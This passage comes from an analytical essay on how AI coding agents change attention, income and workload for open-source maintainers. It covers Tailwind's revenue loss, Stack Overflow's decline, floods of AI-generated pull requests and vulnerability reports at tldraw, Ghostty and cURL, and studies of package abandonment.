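The model keeps τ fixed, though AI agents could plausibly raise or lower it. Doubling τ would halve the number of shared packages even if rewards stayed the same. A higher τ also leads developers to start fewer projects. With the paper's values, doubling τ reduces the number of projects by about 8%. The paper's text describes the opposite effect, but its formula has the correct sign.

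In the model, a rise in τ comes closest to what maintainers such as Stenberg complain about. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects now name burnout as their main concern. Large projects survive most easily when rewards fall, so extra work could threaten packages that a loss of attention would not.

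But τ could also fall. *AI made open source fun again* (Balter, 2026) describes how AI agents took over the tedious work on a 15-year-old WordPress plugin. Reviewing a change now takes Balter minutes instead of evenings. If agents cut upkeep costs by 70% everywhere, the number of shared packages would stay the same even if rewards fell by 70%. Developers would still start fewer projects, and the average package would be about a third worse, because lower upkeep costs make it worthwhile to release weaker ones.

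One plugin is weak evidence about open source in general, and Stenberg is less hopeful. In a passage quoted in *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a thread on the forum Tildes, he says that "writing code the first time was never the problem for any project". He sees maintaining the code as the difficulty, and in his experience AI is much better at finding problems than at fixing them. In the model, AI saves developers money on writing code, which, if he is right, was the part of the work that gave them the least trouble.

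### What is missing for companies

Koren and colleagues list several limitations, three of which matter particularly for companies. The first is that the model has no separate sector for business software. Its typical user is a programmer who combines packages for a single purpose, such as an internal tool. That describes much of the programming inside companies, but it leaves out firms that sell one product to many customers and can charge for access. Open-source projects that earn their money from contracts with such firms would presumably lose less when people stop reading documentation. The economists cite a Grand View Research estimate that large enterprises accounted for more than 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022, so this income is substantial.

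Companies in the model can't do anything to save a package they are about to lose, such as hiring its maintainer or taking over the code, which probably makes the outcome look worse than it would be. The model also leaves out break-ins and outages, which makes the outcome look better. The 64% figure for user welfare is therefore not an estimate of business losses.

The model also has no teams. Koren and colleagues say that larger teams soften the effects only marginally, but they don't show how they reached that conclusion. The simplification does no harm for packages with one maintainer, which make up about half of the most downloaded npm packages. For other packages, the model doesn't distinguish between losing one of five maintainers, which users may not notice, and losing the last one, after which the fixes stop. Because each project is either present or absent, the model can't represent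 the years when a team is gradually shrinking and a company still has time to help.

The model's most serious limitation is its assumption that packages differ only in quality, which is also behind the trouble with the Nebraska example. The economists acknowledge that AI could affect visible applications and little-seen infrastructure quite differently. Most of the components in Black Duck's audits were indirect dependencies, whose documentation programmers had little reason to read even before AI agents. If agents took over the choice of every direct dependency, the developer of map-drawer might lose most of the site's visitors, while the maintainer of address-parser would have about as few as before.

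## Whether maintainers are losing attention and income

Koren and colleagues assume that AI agents can increase the use of a package while its maintainer hears less from users and earns less. Testing this on a real package requires data on its use and on the attention and income its maintainer receives. Registries publish download counts, but projects rarely publish their website visits or sales, and some don't record them. In the post *Are LLMs decimating web traffic and sponsorship options??* on the forum of Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, the writer worried that losing readers would weaken Django's pitch to sponsors, and acknowledged that Django's site had no visitor statistics.

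### Tailwind

The best-documented case is Tailwind, a free tool for styling web pages. The company behind it, Tailwind Labs, earned most of its money from ready-made page designs and components, which sold for a one-time payment of $299, according to PPC Land's *Tech giants rush to sponsor Tailwind CSS after devastating layoffs*. People discovered these products while reading Tailwind's documentation.

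In early January 2026, Tailwind Labs laid off three of its four engineers. Adam Wathan, Tailwind's creator, explained the decision in a GitHub comment reproduced by Willison (2026). He wrote that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, even though Tailwind was more popular than ever.

Wathan was replying to a complaint about a proposal to publish the documentation in a form that AI models could easily read. The proposal had sat untouched for months because it would have given people another reason not to visit the site. In Tighten's podcast interview *AI's Impact on Open Source Funding*, Wathan said it was frustrating to find that changes "good for users are bad for business".

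Revenue was dropping by around $15,000 a month, slowly enough that Wathan kept assuming it had levelled off. Over the Christmas break, Wathan plotted the trend and saw that the company would run out of money for salaries in about six months.

Wathan told Tighten that AI had hurt sales in two ways. People ask AI questions instead of reading the documentation, so fewer of them learn that Tailwind sells anything. They also ask AI to make designs that they might once have bought. The economists' model includes only the lost visits, but Wathan's percentages suggest that these were the smaller problem. Visits fell by 40% and revenue fell by 80%, so the average visit brought in only a third as much money as before.

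AI-made designs probably explain some of that drop in revenue per visit, but Tailwind had other problems. In Startups for the Rest of Us' *What happens when AI starts competing with your open source business?*, Wathan said people were still discovering Tailwind in early 2023, but that everyone had since heard of it. A business that sells to each customer once needs a steady supply of new ones. Free competitors were also becoming more common. Wathan called AI a big part of the story but not necessarily "the whole story".

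The decline also began about two years before the term "vibe coding" appeared, when programmers mostly used AI to answer questions and complete lines of code. A chatbot that explains Tailwind well is enough to keep readers away, even if a person still chooses the package and writes the code. The economists' mechanism may therefore apply more widely than their title suggests, but much of Tailwind's loss can't have been caused by agents.

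News of the layoffs brought in sponsors within days, including Vercel, a hosting company, and Lovable, which makes an AI website builder. Some of the new sponsors had ignored Tailwind's earlier requests. Wathan told Startups for the Rest of Us that sponsorship now covered Tailwind's expenses without any product sales. He doubted this would last, because the sponsors had also gained good publicity, and a company short of money tends to cut such spending first.

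In September 2026, Wathan announced in *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify* that the team would move to Shopify, which provides software for online shops and uses Tailwind heavily. By then, people and automated systems were installing Tailwind more than 110 million times a week. Tailwind remains free and the team still maintains it, but new customers can no longer buy the paid products.

Tailwind therefore lost most of its income without losing its maintainer. Companies that use it may be safer than they were in January, since Shopify has far more money than Tailwind Labs and also needs Tailwind. A little-known project with the same losses would probably not have made the news or found a buyer.

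### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask each other questions. Just before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they were asking more than 100,000 a month, according to Learner. In June 2026 they asked fewer than 1,500. The share of questions that got a response also halved, from around 80%.

Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch. Johannes Wachs and the other researchers who made the estimate compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then worse at. These comparisons make it fairly likely that ChatGPT caused the early drop, but no such comparison covers the much larger fall since then. Programmers discussing the economists' paper on the forum Slashdot also blamed Stack Overflow's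 unfriendliness to beginners and pointed out that most common questions already had answers. Those problems may have contributed, but they were years old by 2022 and can hardly explain a fall of more than 98%.

It is less clear that maintainers have lost much. Anyone can answer a question on Stack Overflow, and a maintainer may be glad if beginners take their questions to a chatbot instead. But maintainers do lose a public record of what confuses people about their packages. Wachs told Learner that these exchanges still happen, but in private, where only OpenAI and Anthropic can learn from them.

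People who teach programming have lost customers too. Josh Comeau, who sells web development courses, told Learner that a course released this year attracted a third as many students as earlier ones, and that others in the business had seen similar declines. Like Tailwind Labs, Comeau depended on people who wanted to learn how something works, but most package maintainers have nothing comparable to sell.

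### The experiments with six AI models

Learner describes experiments by Koren's team that covered many packages and used six AI coding models. Downloads rose sharply for the packages that the models often recommended, but the engagement that usually keeps maintainers working did not rise to match.

This would be the most direct test of the economists' claim, but Learner reports too little to judge it. Learner doesn't give the number of packages or the size of either effect, or explain how the team separated the effect of a recommendation from ordinary growth. That separation matters because AI models tend to recommend packages that are already popular. The paper's January version contains no such experiments, and the abstract of the version that the Centre for Economic Policy Research issued in February doesn't mention them.

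Even if the finding is right, engagement that fails to rise is different from engagement that falls. Suppose a hypothetical package, map-drawer, has 10,000 downloads and 500 website visitors a month. AI agents start recommending it, and downloads rise to 40,000 while visitors stay at 500. If the extra downloads come from people who would never have used map-drawer otherwise, its developer has lost nothing. But in the economists' model, existing users switch to agents. If 70% of them did, only 150 visitors would be left. Learner's description fits the harmless case at least as well as the harmful one.

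A rising download count by itself also doesn't seem to bring in people who want to help. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* describes two field experiments. In one, researchers bought GitHub stars for a random selection of projects containing new Python packages. In the other, they inflated packages' download counts. Neither had a detectable effect on later downloads or on developers' activity in the projects. The packages were new, so the result may not hold for established ones.

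On GitHub, meanwhile, maintainers are hearing from more outsiders. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) covers more than 2 million pull requests and issues (an issue is a bug report or a request) from 294 widely used projects. Pull requests rose after 2025, but maintainers accepted a smaller share of them. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes a widening gap between the number of people who take part in projects and the number who feel responsible for them. Maintainers face duplicate issues and repeated questions from beginners.

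These findings suggest that contact between maintainers and outsiders hasn't fallen in general. The kind of contact the economists mean could still have fallen, because someone can send a pull request without reading the documentation, donating or buying anything.

Calwyn Baldwin of Obsidian Systems argued in TechCentral that AI tools have increased the need for engagement, mainly between senior and junior programmers, who have to work together more closely if the juniors are to learn what the AI does for them. Every company could do this without anyone writing to a maintainer. A greater need for engagement also doesn't show that it is happening.

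### Whether open source ever depended on attention

Many developers object that the economists have described an unusual way of paying for open source. Whitacre (2026), in *Fueling Open Source with Vibes & Money*, accepts that Tailwind "dramatically proved them right" about businesses that rely on attention. But Whitacre regards open source as a way for communities to develop software, not as a business model. On this view, Tailwind Labs ran a business next to an open-source project and subsidized the project with some of the profits, so the business can fail without the project failing.

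Whitacre offers OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger built by vibe coding, as a counterexample. Within three months it had more GitHub stars than the official copy of Linux on the site, and Steinberger was giving it to a foundation instead of building a business on it. One extraordinary success is weak evidence about ordinary packages, but it shows that a new project can still attract a lot of attention. Whitacre also helps run two schemes that raise money for open source, so has a stake in the argument that donations suit open source better than sales.

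When Slashdot users discussed the paper by Koren and colleagues in February 2026, several programmers made a similar objection. One wrote that support contracts and contributions from large companies were far more typical than Tailwind's arrangement. Others replied that this was true of large projects, but that the far more numerous small ones often had only a donation link or ads on their documentation pages. Both sides can be right, because most projects are small but most of the money goes to large ones. Julian Gericke of LSD Open similarly told TechCentral that companies often buy extra features from valuable projects or hire their main developers.

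Most maintainers have no income from open source to lose. Some 60% work unpaid, according to *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes*, a summary of Miranda Heath's report on burnout. If the economists were talking only about money, this would largely settle the dispute in Whitacre's favour.

However, Koren and colleagues also count reputation and job prospects as rewards. Koren told Learner that a developer who wants to be popular with people may ask, "why should I write something that is only used by machines?" Learner credits a popular free project, which showed the paths rivers take downstream, with leading to a job at the Financial Times. More people have looked at the project than at all of Learner's newspaper stories combined.

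But reputation may suffer less than sales. Tailwind became more famous while visits to its documentation fell, and its maintainers can tell any employer how often people install it. Maintainers of small packages that agents add without comment face a greater risk, because users may never learn the packages' names. Contributing to other people's projects may also impress employers less if they suspect that an AI did the work. Steve Ruiz of tldraw told Learner that AI had "obliterated" the social customs around such contributions.

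Surveys of maintainers show that many were unhappy before AI agents arrived. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* presents a survey from 2024 in which 22% had quit maintaining a project and another 36% had considered it. These maintainers could give several reasons:

| Reason for quitting or considering it | Share |
|---|---|
| Other things in life or work took priority | 54% |
| Lost interest | 51% |
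| Burnout | 44% |
| Not paid enough to make it worthwhile | 38% |
| Took too much time | 36% |

The share who named pay had risen from 32% in the previous survey, while the share who named time had fallen from 44%. But the 38% counts only those who had quit or thought about it, so it is about 22% of all the maintainers surveyed. Sonar's list of answers includes being overwhelmed by users' demands, but nothing about hearing from too few users. Some of those who lost interest may have felt ignored, but the survey doesn't distinguish them from people who were simply bored.

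Motives also differ between newcomers and veterans. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that contributors often start for external rewards, such as a better job, and continue for internal ones, such as enjoyment. If so, a loss of attention should discourage people from starting projects more than it drives out long-time maintainers. That agrees with the economists' model, in which the main harm comes from packages that nobody builds. But individuals' motives may change less than the research suggests, if people who wanted a better job leave once they have one and those who enjoy the work stay.

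Whether Whitacre or the economists are right depends on how much of a maintainer's total reward comes from direct contact with users. Koren and colleagues calculate that if 70% of users went through agents, developers would start fewer projects than before unless about 84% of their rewards came from sources that don't depend on how people use packages. That share is quite believable for someone whose employer pays for the work, or who needs the package anyway and enjoys writing it, but Tailwind Labs' share was far lower. No survey has measured the share for maintainers in general.

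### Packages that nobody visits

The evidence of lost income comes from Tailwind, a tool that programmers choose by name, learn from its documentation and may buy extras for. Similar projects probably face similar losses, especially if AI can also produce what they sell. Companies use many such tools, but most components in their software are indirect dependencies, and none of this evidence concerns those.

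One programmer on Slashdot said hardly any of the software they were using (Firefox, the GNOME desktop and Linux) relied on the kind of funding the paper describes. Another replied that Firefox couldn't play video from most websites on a test version of Debian Linux because it couldn't connect to a video component called ffmpeg. This was a compatibility problem and no maintainer had left, but it shows why funding a program doesn't protect all the components it depends on. It isn't evidence that AI has taken anything from the people who maintain those components.

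The few people who contacted the maintainer of the invented address-parser were probably programmers reporting a fault they had traced to it from their own software. An AI agent might instead add a workaround to the company's code, and the maintainer would never hear about the fault. This seems a plausible way for AI to affect obscure packages. The immediate harm would be to the quality of the package's code, because the fault would remain for everyone else, while the maintainer might even welcome getting fewer reports.

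Maintainers who never had an audience could also become resentful. A commenter on Slashdot no longer wanted to release code because AI companies would train their models on it and sell the results. Karen Sandler, who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, a group that defends free software, told Learner that work people had given away out of conviction could end up in proprietary products. A maintainer can object to this without having lost readers or customers, and the economists' model leaves out such objections. No one knows how many maintainers feel strongly enough to stop.

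## How AI-written code and bug reports add to maintainers' work

AI agents can add to maintainers' work, even for maintainers who never had readers or customers to lose to them. A stranger with an agent can write a pull request or bug report in minutes, but the maintainer still has to read it. The economists' model leaves out this extra work, which could wear out even the maintainers of heavily used packages.

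### What a pull request costs the maintainer

Suppose a stranger sends address-parser a change meant to fix how it reads Irish postcodes. Ana, the main maintainer, first has to decide whether the problem exists and whether the package should solve it. She then reads the code, checks that it fits the rest of the package and runs the tests. If something is wrong, she asks for changes and reads the new version. Once she merges the change, she is responsible for it, and the stranger may never come back.

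An agent does nearly all of the stranger's share of this work and none of Ana's. Say she is a volunteer with five hours a week. She gives every pull request a first look of 15 minutes and spends another 30 minutes on each useful one. Then the number of pull requests doubles while the useful share halves:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | 8 | 16 |
| Useful ones | 4 | 4 |
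| First look at all of them | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Full review of the useful ones | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 4 hours | 6 hours |

The package receives four useful changes a week in both cases, but Ana has lost the hour she used to spend on her own ideas and needs another hour to get through all 16 submissions. If she stops after five hours, she gets through about 13. The backlog then grows by nearly three a week, or about 140 a year, and includes some of the useful changes.

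Each stranger may mean well, and one extra pull request does little harm, but together the senders use up Ana's time without paying for it. Economists call this pattern a tragedy of the commons, after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each of them gains by adding one more cow. Unlike the pasture, an open-source project has a maintainer who can close it to outside contributions.

### Projects that shut the gate

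The team behind the drawing tool tldraw did this in January 2026. Ruiz (2026) writes in *Stay away from my trash!* that the AI-made pull requests looked good at first. The tests passed, and the team merged a few. Then Ruiz noticed that the senders ignored the project's template and abandoned large changes because they hadn't signed a required form. Some had sent dozens of pull requests to dozens of projects.

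Ruiz caused part of the problem with a script that used an AI model to turn one-line notes, such as a complaint about a menu, into full bug reports. When a note was too vague, the model made up a cause or a solution. Outsiders' agents treated these reports as accurate and sent fixes for bugs that didn't exist. Before AI, people could see that Ruiz's notes were sloppy and wouldn't have spent an evening working on one.

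Pull requests like these take a long time to reject because they look correct. If each of Ana's 12 useless ones took half an hour instead of 15 minutes, her weekly total would rise to nine hours.

Ruiz also asks, beyond the complaint about quality, "why would I want someone else to write it?" if writing the code is now the easy part. The tldraw team uses AI itself and knows the code better than outside contributors do, so it can often make a change faster than it can review one of theirs. tldraw's *Contributing* page still invites bug reports and feature requests, but not code.

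Ghostty, a terminal program, restricts how contributors use AI. *Updated AI usage policy for contributions*, posted by Ghostty's founder Mitchell Hashimoto (mitchellh, 2026), lets outsiders use AI only for issues that the maintainers have already accepted, and bars anyone who sends bad AI-made work from contributing. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* also requires contributors to name the tool they used and to be able to explain their changes without its help. Hashimoto guessed that bad contributions had increased tenfold or more. He didn't object to AI itself, which many of Ghostty's maintainers use daily, and he offered to keep helping beginners who put it aside and make an effort.

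Hashimoto introduced Vouch, a tool that lets a project refuse contributions from anyone a trusted person hasn't vouched for. Open-source projects used to trust strangers by default, which he thinks worked because contributing took effort.

GitHub has been adding similar controls for everyone. A setting added in February lets a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have permission to change its code. In June GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, then a way to stop outsiders from opening issues, as Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) reports. Since August, an organization has been able to set one cap for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

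The cap is the cleverest of these because it makes the sender share the work. Someone who has reached it must finish or withdraw one pull request before opening another. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests from an AI agent count towards its user's limit, and that maintainers can exempt people they trust. The cap works well against one person who sends twenty pull requests, but it helps Ana much less if her 16 come from 16 people.

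Shutting strangers out can also leave a project short of maintainers later. One of Ruiz's first big contributions to open source was a set of arrowheads for another drawing tool, Excalidraw. The maintainers closed his first attempt and asked for a discussion of the problem, then accepted a new version after several rounds of design work. A company with a paid team, like tldraw, can do without such newcomers, but a volunteer project has few other places to find its next maintainer.

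### False reports at cURL

Maintainers can leave a pull request for a month without much harm, but leaving a vulnerability report that long is riskier because an attacker may find the same bug and exploit it.

Someone who finds a suspected security flaw in cURL traditionally reports it on HackerOne, a site for handling such reports, where only a few trusted people can read the report, according to cURL's disclosure policy. The security team first tries to reproduce the flaw, which is much easier if the report includes a script that triggers it. The team then decides how serious the flaw is, using labels that Stenberg describes in *Scrutinize our assessments*, including one for "no vulnerability at all". If the flaw is real, somebody has to write a fix and a test, work out which past versions contain the flaw, and write a public advisory. The advisory includes a CVE number, which identifies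 the flaw in an international catalogue that companies use to check their software.

Maintainers have to complete the first of these steps to find out that a report is false, and can then skip the rest. Until this year, cURL paid a bounty for real flaws, which also gave outsiders a reason to submit reports they weren't sure of. Stenberg dates the bounty scheme's decline to the second half of 2024.

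By the middle of 2025, the team was getting about two reports a week. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) judged about 20% of that year's reports to be AI slop, meaning plausible text that describes no real flaw. Only about 5% described a genuine vulnerability. The other three quarters were neither, so AI doesn't account for all the bad reports. Stenberg thought people were also writing more bad reports themselves, though he often suspected AI without being able to tell.

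The problem had worsened by Christmas. According to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, one of the nine reports that arrived in one week was real. Some of the others took a long time to disprove, and one report from that period was 736 lines long.

cURL stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026, after Stenberg had tried milder measures. He listed them in a talk covered by LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked people reporting bugs to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also shamed them publicly, which worked a little.

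### Real reports at cURL

The number of reports fell at first, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, cautiously noted. The project had moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, but it found GitHub unsuitable and moved back on 1 March, still without paying anyone. It then received more reports than before, and most of them were good.

In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) reported in April that curl was receiving twice as many security reports as in 2025. Of these, 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and he no longer considered AI slop a problem. Removing the reward for reports may have discouraged people who were gambling on a payment, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Stenberg asked around informally, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel,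 described the same trend. Better AI models are the more likely cause.

For cURL's team, this was harder than the slop. By late May, when five of the maintainers met in Prague, more than one report a day was coming in (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*). At the rates Stenberg gives, the team had gone from one real vulnerability every ten weeks in early 2025 to about one a week. Roughly 43% of this year's reports before November described bugs that were worth fixing but posed no danger, according to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. So about four of every seven reports led to further work, whereas most reports in 2025 were rejected.

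The same thing would happen to Ana. If three-quarters of her 16 weekly pull requests were useful instead of one-quarter, they would take her ten hours instead of six. Her package would be better as a result, provided she didn't give up maintaining it.

In May, Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on these reports. He was working more than his usual 50 or so hours a week on cURL, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about it. He wrote that he could have ignored the reports, but he felt responsible for software that runs on billions of devices.

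In July, the team closed its HackerOne form for vulnerability reports, kept serving paying customers, and told everyone else to come back in August. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers travelled, reviewed features that had been waiting, and remembered why they enjoyed the work. Several other projects also took a break.

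No company bought a support contract for cover during the month. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. It seems at least as likely that most of them never heard about the gap, since few firms know what is in their software. He knew of no attack that had exploited the gap, but said it was too early to be sure.

On 15 September, six weeks after the team returned, a researcher at Anthropic found cURL's worst flaw of the year using the company's new scanner for open-source code. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg thought a successful attack was very unlikely outside a laboratory, but still rated the flaw high severity, a rating cURL had given only twice since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the scanner had found it in early July,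 anyone without a support contract would have waited about a month for the team to deal with the report.

Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* reports 24 security fixes in that release. By mid-November, he had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year (*Actual curl rewrites in rust*). In April, he had expected closer to 50 for the whole year.

On 26 October, cURL began asking people to report less serious flaws in public. Stenberg described the key maintainers as overloaded and close to their limit, and hoped that outsiders would help check reports and write fixes. He accepted that attackers could now read about these flaws before a fixed version was released. Companies that run cURL now bear a little more risk because its maintainers are overworked, even though none of them has left.

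### How much of the work is worth doing

Finding flaws before attackers do is good for the companies that use cURL. By Stenberg's count, AI scanners led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in less than a year, before this year's most capable models arrived. A single scan with Mythos, an Anthropic model, then found about twenty more bugs with hardly any false alarms. The scan also labeled five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but after several hours of checking, the team confirmed one.

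A larger batch came in November, when Anthropic's scanner sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. cURL had signed up for the service, so this was work it had asked for. The team sorted them as follows:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only four of the 45 were useless, far better than anything cURL got in 2025. But Stenberg pointed out that AI tends to find bugs no user has run into, often through combinations of settings nobody would choose. When he wrote about the batch, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and he was wondering whether to stay in the scheme.

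Maintainers can also spend time justifying a refusal to treat a minor bug as a security vulnerability. In late 2025 somebody reported that cURL could accept the wrong security certificate for a web address that begins with a dot. Such addresses are invalid on the ordinary internet. The team fixed the bug on 8 December but didn't give it a CVE number, and the reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked Stenberg for his reasons in February, May and June. He gave much the same answer each time, and MITRE then agreed with him.

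Maintainers can also use AI to review submissions faster. If a tool cut Ana's first look from 15 minutes to five, her 16 pull requests would take three hours and 20 minutes, less than the original eight did. cURL has AI tools comment on its pull requests, and Stenberg says the merged code would be worse without them. However, people still review everything, so the tools improve the code without clearly saving time. They help even less with vulnerability reports, where the slow parts are judging how serious a flaw is and writing a reliable fix. The scanner's suggested fixes were sometimes almost right, but more often a person had to do the work.

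### Whether anyone has quit

None of these sources measures maintainers' total workload. Stenberg counts reports rather than hours. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* says the number of merged pull requests nearly doubled in a year, but each one could have taken two minutes or two days. The falling acceptance rate in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* is consistent with Ana being overloaded, but also with her rejecting bad work at a glance. Stenberg's long days and Balter's quick reviews of a WordPress plugin are individual experiences. Measuring the overall effect would require comparing the hours people spend on a project before and after AI, including the hours it saves them.

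Stenberg, Ruiz and Hashimoto haven't quit, but their projects have cut back contact with strangers. They don't mention anyone in their accounts who quit because of AI-made contributions. cURL's security team had seven members when Stenberg described it in an earlier post and six in October 2026, but he gives no reason for the change and says that membership varies. The team fixed 281 bugs in the six weeks before its October release, so it doesn't appear to be giving up.

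They are also unusually well placed to cope. Stenberg earns a full-time income from cURL, has five experienced colleagues, and gets support from other programmers when he announces a month off. A lone volunteer who has had enough can stop answering, and probably won't write a blog post about it. So the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has quit.

The flood of vulnerability reports has at least reached packages that companies rarely notice. Stenberg's informal poll included libtiff, which reads image files, and urllib3, which many Python programs use to fetch web pages. Researchers with AI scanners have good reason to pick such packages, because a flaw in one can affect thousands of programs. If they scanned address-parser, Ana would have to handle their reports within her five hours as well.

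## What happens to a package when its maintainer stops

Suppose Ana, now the only active maintainer of address-parser, takes a demanding new job and stops working on the package. The delivery company's parcel-tracking page still works the next morning. What the company notices after that depends on how Ana leaves and whether anyone replaces her.

| What happens | What the company sees | What it has to do |
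|---|---|---|
| Ana goes silent | No new versions and no replies to bug reports | Work out that she has gone, then replace or repair the package |
| Ana announces the end | A notice, perhaps with a date | Replace the package before someone finds a flaw |
| A volunteer takes over | New versions from an unfamiliar name | Usually nothing |
| A foundation or company takes over | New versions from a new owner | Usually nothing |
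| Someone starts a fork, a separately maintained copy | A second package with a different name | Switch to the fork |
| The owner moves new versions to a paid licence | New versions that it can't use for free | Pay, switch, or stay on the last free version |

Open-source licences don't oblige Ana to arrange any of this. In IT Brew's *The challenge of continuity in open-source development* (2026), Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, says that open source is "abandoned the minute you slap that license on it".

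A maintainer's departure is hardest to recognize when nobody announces it. *Weekend at Bernies* (2026), a blog post, covers 5,874 code repositories behind critical packages in 16 registries. In May 2026, 713 of them (12.1%) were dead, meaning that either the owner had archived the repository, which makes it read-only, or outsiders had sent bug reports or pull requests over the past year and nobody with permission to change the code had done anything. Owners had archived only 322 of the 713. The other 391 still accepted bug reports, so a company could easily think someone was reading them.

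It is usually good news when someone takes over a package. Learner recounts that Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, gave up the final say over it in 2018 because of the stress, and other people kept it going. But a company can't easily judge a volunteer it has never heard of. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports that the new maintainer of the npm package event-stream turned out to be a thief.

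After a licence change, the last free version stays free but may get no more fixes, so a company that refuses to pay can end up with an abandoned package even though the developers are still working on newer versions. HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, in this way. In TechTarget's *CNCF Ingress Nginx retirement could leave some users at risk*, Heinan Cabouly, an architect at a medical device company, said the company had moved to OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, after asking who was backing it.

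### Why an abandoned package keeps working

Code doesn't wear out, and the delivery company has its own copy of address-parser. npm will normally keep supplying the last version too. If the package is forty lines that split an address into street and town, it might work for ten years without a change. The most heavily used dead packages in *Weekend at Bernies* are nearly all small npm utilities like this, each with three to five million dependent repositories.

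Eventually something around the package changes. A country might introduce a new postcode format, or a new version of JavaScript might drop a function that address-parser calls. The company would probably notice quickly, because addresses would come out wrong or the page would stop loading.

A company that uses an abandoned package might not notice a security flaw, since the package works normally until someone attacks it. *Weekend at Bernies* counts 110 published security warnings about critical packages for which no fixed version exists. Sometimes someone else has written the fix, but only the missing maintainer's account can publish it. Among the dead packages and the dormant ones, which have little activity but still get an occasional response, 1,414 have only one account that can publish. The makers of Linux distributions add such fixes themselves, but nobody does this for npm and PyPI.

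An abandoned package can also keep the company from getting a fix to a different package. Say address-parser depends on a package called text-reader and is set to use only version 2. If text-reader's maintainers release version 3 to fix a flaw, the delivery company's tools will keep installing version 2, because Ana isn't there to change address-parser's requirement.

### How often maintainers leave

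In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They started with the 500 most-starred projects in each of six groups of programming languages, then removed unsuitable ones, such as those with less than two years of history. They defined a project's key developers as the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half its files. They counted a key developer as gone if that person's last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one.

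In 315 projects (16%), all the key developers had left at least once. Of these projects, 128 (41%) survived, meaning that at least one new person had become a key developer after the most recent loss. Usually only one person did, and in 64% of cases that person arrived within a year. The researchers also surveyed 33 of these new key developers. The most common motive, which 17 mentioned, was that they used the project themselves, in some cases at work. A company whose programmers know a package therefore has some chance of supplying its next maintainer. Five of those surveyed had struggled to get access to the original repository.

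These figures are probably too optimistic. If Ana stops and nobody else touches address-parser, her last commit is also the project's most recent one, so this definition doesn't count her as having left. Avelino and colleagues also removed projects that their owners had labeled unmaintained. Both choices leave out projects that ended completely, which makes departures look rarer and survival more common. But 59% of the losses happened in a project's first two years, when companies were probably less likely to rely on it.

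In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues counted the projects that ended completely among 28,100 npm packages with at least 10,000 downloads in some month between January 2015 and December 2020. They considered a package abandoned if its maintainers had archived it or posted a notice of abandonment, or if at least two years of regular work were followed by two years with no activity. By this definition, maintainers abandoned 4,108 packages (15%) in the six years. The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and stars as the others, so popularity offered little protection against abandonment.

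That is about 2.4% a year. A company that used 1,000 such packages would have seen maintainers abandon around 24 of them each year, well before AI agents wrote much code. The true number was probably higher, because the method needed two years of data both before and after a silent departure, so it could detect only those in the middle of the period.

Most users kept abandoned packages. Miller and colleagues studied 2,288 active GitHub projects that directly used an abandoned package. By September 2023, 419 of them (18%) had removed it, after an average of 13.5 months, while 44% of a similar sample installed a security fix when one came out. Users were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package at any given time if its maintainer had posted a notice, so Ana posting one before she left would help a good deal.

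Public projects with contributors from companies were no more likely than others to remove an abandoned package. Companies might respond better in their private code, which was not in the sample, since some have rules against unsupported software. Doing nothing can also be sensible, because many abandoned dependencies never cause any trouble. Miller, He and colleagues therefore interviewed 22 maintainers for *Designing Abandabot* about when abandonment matters.

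A company has fewer options when the abandoned package is an indirect dependency. The delivery company can't remove address-parser, because redirect-handler and map-drawer depend on it. It has to persuade their maintainers to drop address-parser, or replace both packages. But the average abandoned package in Miller and colleagues' study was used directly by only about 19 active public projects, so a few maintainers could protect many companies if they acted.

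### The retirement of Ingress NGINX

Many companies run their programs on Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages programs across a group of computers called a cluster. Requests from outside the cluster pass through an ingress controller, which sends each one to the right program. When a customer of the delivery company looks up a parcel, the controller sends the request to the tracking program rather than the billing program. Ingress NGINX was one of the most popular ingress controllers. It contains nginx, a web server that a different team still maintains.

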